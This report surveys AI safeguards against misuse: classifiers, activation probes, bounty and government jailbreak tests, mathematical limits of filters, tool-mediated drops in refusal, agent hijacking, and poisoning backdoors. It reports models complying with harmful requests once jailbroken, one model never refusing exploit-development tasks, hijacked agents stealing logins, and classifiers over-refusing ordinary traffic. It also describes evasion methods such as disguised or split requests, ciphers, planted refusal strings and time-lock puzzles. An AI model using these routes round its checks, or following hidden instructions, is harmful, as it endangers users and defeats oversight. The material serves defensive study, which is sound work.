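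The first version tested by human attackers was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 per successful report. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of a typical answer from the helpful-only model. None of the 113 reports met this standard for all ten questions, and nine met it for more than six. When Anthropic required full detail, no report met the standard for more than five questions.

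According to Anthropic, the testers behind the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some asked such innocent versions of the questions that the answers would have been little use to a weapon-maker. Others obtained long, rambling answers that earned points through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which even a perfect classifier could not have prevented.

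The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built smaller classifiers with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. These classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack this kind of system for a week. It reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the system over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers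 unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after a successful attack.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His objection is strong when a single answer can do serious harm. Anthropic's choice makes more sense for long technical processes in which a novice needs help at most steps. Based on its best tester's results, the company assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at any step. If a process requires a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one attempt at each. An attacker who can retry a step with another jailbreak, or who already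 knows the difficult parts, has a much better chance.

### Judging an answer together with its prompt

The original system judged prompts and answers separately, so attackers could get past it by splitting or disguising harmful content until neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own.

Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks of this kind on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. A novice would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. However, the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less,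 as Anthropic acknowledges.

The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, appeared in January 2026. Its first change was to replace the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer in the context of the prompt. A code word that seems innocent in the answer is easier to recognise beside the instructions that defined it. This change increased the compute needed to run the safeguard by 50%, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

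The second change was a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small one can raise many false alarms because each only leads to a second check. In the version Anthropic tested, it used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. On average, the cascade therefore used 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 times as much compute as running the large classifier on every exchange. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that, so the next saving had to come from there.

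### A linear probe on the model's activations

The third change was to use a linear probe as the first stage. A probe needs no language model of its own, because it uses activations that the main model has already computed. Let $a_t$ be the model's activations at token $t$, from all layers, joined into one long list. The probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

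where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, for example, and a score of 3 becomes 0.95. Anthropic calculates that for one open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

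The system averages scores over neighbouring tokens to keep one stray high score from blocking a harmless answer. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange and a harmless one can open with the same harmless words. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe's score for that opening towards 0.5. Anthropic instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

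On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted sum of their scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reports about 1% extra computation and argues that a model's internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output.

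### Thirteen vulnerabilities, then two, five and one

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version. It counted a serious vulnerability when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The "earlier design" in the table is a newer build of the original system, and the costs are relative to that build.

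| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the earlier design, but the counts are small. Suppose the two were equally robust and every query had the same independent chance of exposing a vulnerability. Each of the 15 vulnerabilities would then have had a probability of $p = 226/921 \approx 0.245$ of turning up in the exchange classifier's test. The probability that two or fewer did so is

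$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k} p^k (1-p)^{15-k} \approx 0.25.$$

A difference at least this large in favour of the exchange classifier would arise by chance one time in four. Pooling the three newer systems, which is reasonable because they all judge answers in context, strengthens the evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because the queries were not really independent, as a tester who finds a weakness may use it in several reports. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the payments before testing the last two systems.

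Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The paid testers had also not found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the cascade. However, Anthropic says in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a specialist could do.

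### Probes at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones. A simple probe averages its scores over the prompt, so a short harmful request buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code hardly changes the average. Using the highest score instead can catch the request, but a longer prompt has more tokens that might score high by accident.

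As a compromise, the team averaged over windows of ten tokens and took the highest average. The table compares this method with three alternatives. The maximum probe in the table is the most extreme of several the team tried, and the last row is a full language model given written instructions for spotting attacks.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
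|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Maximum over the prompt | 0.0% | 38.5% | 82.1% | 6.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive. The best results came from a cascade that used the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

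Kramár and colleagues created the adaptive attacks by having a model rewrite each harmful request as part of a story. The chosen probe missed 42.5% of these attacks, and the team concedes that its techniques do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attackers. The probes examined only the prompt, so they could not use clues in the answer.

In GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the answer pauses when these classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, and a separate check determines whether it may continue. Another monitor identifies conversations about biology or cybersecurity, then uses a reasoning model to compare the answer with OpenAI's policy. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

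OpenAI extended its monitoring of high-risk accounts to use more context for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the increase to new training methods, so it isn't evidence that the classifiers improved.

### False positives in ten million exchanges

A small error rate still affects many people when a classifier checks every conversation. Out of ten million harmless exchanges, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.38% would block 38,000, and one with a rate of 0.05% would block 5,000. The 0.05% rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that Anthropic's final system checked in the background.

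Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but much of it came before the new design. Anthropic's rebuild of the earlier system refused only 0.073% of traffic. The cascade without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system's 0.05%. The original 0.38% was also uncertain. It represents 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic reports was not statistically significant.

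The refusal rate also depends on the range of subjects the classifiers cover. The 0.38% figure was for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the same improved method to a constitution for all the weapons in its first test, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Even when a classifier is very accurate, most of the exchanges it blocks may be harmless. Suppose ten out of ten million exchanges are real attempts to get weapons advice, and the classifier catches all ten. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also blocks about 5,000 harmless exchanges, so 99.8% of its blocks are mistakes. A company therefore can't reasonably treat one block as proof of bad intent, though repeated blocks on one account are stronger evidence.

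The errors are also more common on some subjects than others. Anthropic found a larger increase in refusals on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so the classifiers will block a chemistry student far more often than the average user. Developers can reduce the effect of these errors. Anthropic passes most of Claude Fable's blocked requests to an older model. OpenAI removes the system-level cyber safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol for verified defenders in its programme, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* explains.

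### Blocking other people's requests

Attackers can also exploit false positives to deny service to other users. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) reversed the usual jailbreak search by looking for short, harmless-looking strings that make a classifier label any request unsafe. Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, block more than 97% of users' requests.

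For this attack, the attacker needs the classifier's weights to run the most effective search, and a way to insert the string into the victim's requests. A company can keep its weights private, although an attacker may be able to imitate a private classifier by querying it many times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could insert the string by tampering with the prompt template that a program adds to everything its user types. Insertion is becoming easier as models work as agents that read web pages, emails and files written by strangers.

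In one version of this problem, attackers did not need to search for a string that triggers a refusal, because Anthropic had documented one so that developers could test how their software handles refusals. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes how an attacker could halt Claude's work by planting the string in material it would read. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026.

Criminals and spies have tried the same idea on security tools. The security company ESET found a malicious script, aimed at a target in Ukraine, with a decoy request about nuclear weapons in a comment. The comment did nothing when the script ran, and was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an analysis of a similar trick, according to which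 conventional detection methods still work on such files. The trick does most damage where a company treats a missing answer from the scanner as a clean result. ESET recommends that a refusal trigger further checks.

### Why no filter can catch everything

Two groups have argued mathematically that filters have limits that better training can't remove. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with computer programs. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted. A filter that has to judge all code therefore can't always be right. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones. But predicting what an unfamiliar program will do is also hard in practice, as the long history of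 virus detection shows.

Their second argument concerns disguised answers of limited length. Suppose a filter must block every forbidden text $x$ and every reversible disguise $g(x)$ that the user can decode. For any permitted text $y$, some reversible transformation turns $x$ into $y$, and the filter can't detect whether the user has the key, so it must block $y$ too. A consistent filter must therefore block either all texts or none.

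The proof allows the user to hold any key, including one that turns a cake recipe into weapon instructions. Someone with that key would already have the instructions and would not need the model. A realistic attacker needs a general method, such as encryption, and a model that can apply it without mistakes. The drop in Claude's GPQA scores shows that even simpler disguises can make a model less accurate, although a model with a tool for running code could encrypt text reliably.

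The third argument, which may be the most practical, is that a user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Ransomware, for instance, consists largely of functions that ordinary software also uses. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can catch this, however accurate it is. However, the attacker must know how the parts fit together, and monitoring an account across conversations might reveal the pattern.

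Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a result about filters that are much weaker than the model they protect. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a standard example, the sender multiplies two secret primes, $p$ and $q$, to get $N$, and the solution is the remainder when

$$2^{2^t}$$

is divided by $N$. Without the primes, the solver has to square a number $t$ times, one step after another, and extra processors don't help. The sender can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent $2^t$ to its remainder on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p = 3$, $q = 11$ and $t = 10$, the exponent 1,024 shrinks to 4, and the solution is $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can recover them from $N$.

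An attacker can lock a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. There are many ways to write an innocent prompt, and the choice among them can carry information. If a message can open with any of four greetings, the greeting can encode two bits. A model with enough computing time recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

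The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and it shows only that some model exists for which filtering fails. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct is contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks. Two further versions of the theorem cover stronger filters, but they assume that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has its own public key.

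They prove a separate result for filters that check answers, and it holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. But the proof assumes that an answer can be harmful in a way that no efficient filter can detect. That assumption could hold for a subtle business plan with damaging consequences, but it less clearly holds for plain instructions for making a weapon.

All of these results concern filters outside the model. Probes use the model's activations, so the theorems don't rule out a probe that detects the instruction once the model has unlocked it. They also don't show that such a probe would succeed, and the probes at Google missed many disguised requests that involved no cryptography. The theorems are consistent with the recent move towards probes, though developers adopted probes largely because they take little compute to run.

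### Raising the attacker's costs

The usual reply to these arguments, which Glukhov and colleagues make themselves, is that an imperfect safeguard can still be useful. Computer security often deals with problems that have no complete solution, and uses measures such as access controls and user monitoring to reduce the risk. OpenAI likewise describes its cyber safeguards as making malicious use harder at scale.

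The strength of this defence depends on how much effort it takes to get around it. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions under Anthropic's earlier design, and 100 hours to find the only one that did so under the exchange classifier. That would deter casual users but probably not a well-funded group. The effort also falls mainly on whoever finds the jailbreak first. If that person publishes it, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer notices and blocks it. Patching one jailbreak does not necessarily make the next one hard to find. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent.

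## Jailbreak tests on released models

A developer's own tests show how its safeguards perform against the attackers it chose. Government institutes and independent researchers have also attacked finished products, which each combine training and classifiers differently. The best-protected products have become harder to jailbreak, especially on biological weapons, but the UK government's testers have so far jailbroken every system they tried. The tests provide little evidence about which safeguards made the products more robust.

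### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems since late 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI said its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models without safeguards. Anthropic had found that two ways of disguising a request made Claude much worse at science questions, but AISI's result suggests that skilled attackers can avoid much of that loss.

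The clearest sign of progress is the increase in the time an expert needed to jailbreak a leading system. AISI tested two such systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, roughly 40 times as long. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's training on written policies, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks.

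The factor of 40 comes from only two systems, which AISI does not name. The expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability on the first system but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second, so part of the difference reflects whether a working attack had already been published. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack.

Expert time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

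### Protection varies by company and subject

Progress looks much slower outside the best-defended products. AISI found that some systems could be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks, while others released at about the same time took specialists many hours. The same model could also be far easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biological misuse. Protection varied even within a subject, with some models answering certain forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

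A company may build a monitoring model for one type of misuse and leave the rest to refusal training. Some subjects are also easier to restrict because they have few harmless uses. Blocking detailed questions about enhancing a virus would annoy a fairly small number of biologists, but blocking questions about software flaws would affect security teams everywhere.

Models' general capability was only very weakly related to their robustness in a test by AISI. The test used attacks from the Agent Security Challenge, a public contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. AISI compared how often the attacks succeeded on each model with the model's score on the GPQA science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

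In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with leading AI companies, Davies cites the same figure and, like AISI, argues that robustness comes from investment in defences. This is plausible, but the contest only shows that capability predicts robustness poorly. To show that investment predicts it well, researchers would need to know what each company spent on defences.

A model's greater capability can help an attacker. If the model understands a rare language or a code that a smaller monitoring model does not, the attacker can hold the whole conversation in that language or code.

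### American and Chinese models

In September 2025, the US agency NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

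CAISI is not a neutral party, since it did the evaluation under a presidential plan for American leadership in AI, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". But independent testers have found similar weaknesses in a later DeepSeek model. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities, but three attack strategies succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

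CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results for a newer Chinese model, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the results for whichever worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

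CAISI got a different result when it gave GLM-5.2 tasks to carry out instead of questions to answer. In ten tasks, the model had to develop working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when nothing in the request sounds malicious.

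The harm from this willingness depends on how well the model can do the work. On the full set of 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had switched off the American models' classifiers to measure their abilities. An attacker could therefore choose between a weaker model that never refused and stronger models with more safeguards.

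### Several causes at once

Neither CAISI evaluation shows why the American models did better. In the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI tested Claude and GPT-5.5 as offered to the public, with any classifiers their developers had added. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without extra safeguards, as many users of open-weight models would. This fairly compares what users of each model face, but it doesn't separate the effect of refusal training from that of classifiers. CAISI also notes that results might differ on Z.ai's own service.

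It is less clear which safeguards were active in the DeepSeek study. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that all the models ran from local copies of their weights. That can't be right for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, because their developers have not released the weights. CAISI must have reached those models through an online service, where other safeguards may have been running.

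CAISI could have separated some of these causes by testing the same jailbreak requests on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with and without classifiers. The difference in results would have shown how much the classifiers contributed. CAISI already had access to the versions without classifiers, which it used to measure capability. Anthropic ran a similar comparison with its own prompts and found that classifiers stopped far more attacks than refusal training did.

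Account bans are harder to study this way. A company may suspend a real attacker after several blocked requests, which delays the attacker and may cost them money. Testers working with the company's permission presumably don't get suspended, so the hours experts spend on a test may understate the effort of a real attack. Short automated tests don't measure the effect of bans either, because they end before the company has time to notice a pattern and act on it.

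### Averages and best attacks

Xu and colleagues tested ten models from several developers with 13 published attacks, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The average success rates suggest that some newer models are much more robust. The table also shows the success rate of the most effective attack on each model, because an attacker can choose whichever method works best.

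| Model | Average of 13 attacks | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini (2024) | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 61.8% | 95.0% |

o1-mini is about three and a half times as robust as GPT-3.5 Turbo on average, but its advantage is much smaller when measured by the most effective attack. The most effective method against both o1-mini and Claude hides the harmful request inside a harmless-looking task, such as completing a piece of code. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were no more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo despite being newer.

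HarmBench appeared in early 2024, so later models may do better on it because their developers trained on its questions. Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on the benchmark. The average attack success rate fell by 27.9 percentage points, from 60.0% to 32.1%. On new questions, chosen to overlap with HarmBench as little as possible, it fell by 26.1 points. The best newer models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 19.8% on HarmBench.

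Xu and colleagues conclude that the newer models' gains come mainly from better data, training and red-teaming. Their evidence counts against simple memorisation, because the two newer models led the older ones by 40.2 points on HarmBench and still led by 36.0 points on the new questions. But fine-tuning on one public benchmark closed about 70% of the gap on both sets of questions. A fairly modest amount of training on harmful requests can apparently reproduce much of the newer models' advantage, at least against these 13 attacks. The experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models also began refusing harmless requests.

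The published results for fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench are identical to those for fine-tuned Qwen on the new questions for all 13 attacks. This is very unlikely to be chance, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error, and the averages that depend on it may be wrong.

### Counting the attacker's computation

An attack success rate treats a jailbreak that works at once and one that works on the tenth attempt as equal, provided both fall within the limit on attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead measure how much computation an attacker spends. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ arithmetic operations to process $L$ tokens. For an attack that puts a request into a ready-made template, the cost of one attempt is

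$$c = 2N_M L_M + 2N_J L_J,$$

where $M$ is the model under attack and $J$ is a judge model that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Other attacks add further terms. PAIR pays for a model that rewrites the prompt, and each step of GCG tests 128 candidate strings and calculates how to improve them.

Ehghaghi and colleagues then find the average computation an attack needs to succeed on half of the harmful requests. They apply this measure to Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a version from every stage of training. The table gives the computation in trillions of operations, followed by the attack success rate after ten steps.

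| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| After preference optimisation | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| After reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

The model was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, and further training made it easier to attack. All four versions come from one training process, so comparing them gives better evidence about what causes the difference in robustness than comparing models from different companies. A developer who tests an early version and releases a later one could overestimate the released model's robustness.

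Safety training that helps against one attack can apparently make another easier. In a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-4B, one with additional reinforcement learning for safety, the extra training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The success rate of template attacks barely changed, falling from 86% to 83%.

Larger models took more computation to break, partly because each query to them takes more. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as the 0.5-billion-parameter version, but the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each query takes about 14 times as much. GCG's success rate after ten steps, which was 73% on the larger model compared with 99% on the smaller one, is better evidence that the larger model was more robust.

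The measure also counts the compute used for judging, which a human attacker could avoid by reading the answers. The judge reads about 2,000 tokens per attempt and the target writes about 250, so if both models have 8 billion parameters, judging accounts for almost nine-tenths of the compute in a template attack. By the formula, one attempt would take about 36 trillion operations, but the published total for the base model is only 9 trillion. The ratios between models are therefore safer to use than the totals.

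All of these attacks took little compute. Running GCG for ten steps on 200 harmful requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the attack with the highest average success rate, about two-thirds, used fewer than 6,000 tokens per goal, while a less successful attack used 444,000.

Computation is a useful measure of effort for attacks that a program can run unaided, but a poor one for inventing a new jailbreak, which may take mostly a person's time. AISI's figures in hours and the operations counted by Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore apply to different kinds of attacker.

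### Other languages and codes

Jailbreaks that translate a request into another language have become less effective. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a translation attack succeeded 50% of the time on average against four older models and 16.5% against six newer ones. The rates were lower on the new questions, but the newer models again resisted the attack more often.

Newer models did not show the same improvement against attacks that use ciphers. The average success rate was 28% for the older models and 27% for the newer ones, with large differences within both groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers in only 9.5% of cases, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 42.5%. The older model may have been bad at reading ciphers. This fits Wei and colleagues' warning that disguised requests could become more of a problem as models become more capable.

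A classifier can have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues equipped two open models with Hidden State Guard, a classifier that examines a model's activations before the model answers. For 11 of the 13 attacks, it stopped at least 96% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. For translated requests, it stopped only 20% on one model and 49% on the other, and it also did badly against an attack spread over several turns of conversation. The models were otherwise unchanged, so this experiment isolates the effect of one safeguard, unlike the comparisons between companies.

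Ehghaghi and colleagues found that jailbreaking a single model took up to about five times as much computation for some categories of harm as for others. Extra safety training raised the computation needed overall but left some categories easy to attack. A company that reports only an average could miss these weak categories.

### Harmful requests carried out through tools

Many models now work as agents, using tools to send emails, change files or run programs. Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in conversation, and a model that refuses to explain a crime may still carry it out.

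Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, using eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the same harmful requests in several settings. In one, the model could only reply in text. In another, it could see relevant tools but was told to reply in conversation. In the last, it was told to use the tools. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

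| Model | Text only | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Telling a model it was an agent made little difference when it had no tools, but refusals dropped once the tools were visible, even if the model was supposed to answer in text. Conversational tests were also a poor guide to which models would do well, since Llama and Gemma had almost the same refusal rate in text but very different rates with tools.

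With tools available, the models still recognised harm, and Rodríguez and colleagues could read from the models' activations whether a request was harmful. But a request had to seem considerably more harmful before the model refused it. Among requests that a model had refused both with and without tools, GCG overcame the refusal more often, and in fewer steps, when the model was using tools.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to score conversations but looked for particular tool calls when the model had tools. Still, their experiment helps explain CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, which refused most malicious questions but never refused to develop an attack. CAISI's practical tasks, unlike its questions, also did not state a malicious purpose. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the requests the same and still found that tools reduced refusals,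 so the missing purpose may not fully explain CAISI's result.

Agents also face attacks from people other than their users. In agent hijacking, as CAISI describes it, someone hides malicious instructions in an email, website or other material that the agent will read. The user has asked for nothing harmful, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not directly address these attacks. In CAISI's simulated tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow such instructions. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole the user's login details.

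GLM-5.2 did much better. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI hid in emails, calendar events and documents succeeded. CAISI then ran an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed models. This supports CAISI's advice that tests should be adapted to the system being tested.

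### How long safeguards can delay misuse

Prompt-based tests understate the risk from open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix a jailbreak in copies already downloaded. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

This limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Even if nobody can jailbreak the leading closed model, an open model with the same abilities will probably appear later. AISI calls the time until then an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software before attackers can easily find the flaws.

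The delay before open models match closed ones may be short. In 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. These figures cover only cyber abilities, and the delay could be longer for biology if developers of open models filter the relevant knowledge out of their training data.

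## Data poisoning against filtered and refusal-trained models

Data poisoning happens much earlier than a jailbreak, which targets the finished model. The attacker puts text where the developer will collect it and has no control over what the developer does next. Filtering and refusal training both come later, so either might remove the poison. The evidence so far suggests that filters for toxic or dangerous text will often miss poison that looks harmless, and that safety training removes some backdoors but not others.

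### 250 documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the poison's share of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison by that share, which made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

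They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison made up

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

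of the training tokens. For the smallest it was 0.0035%, about 20 times as much, with a similar effect. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the dilution.

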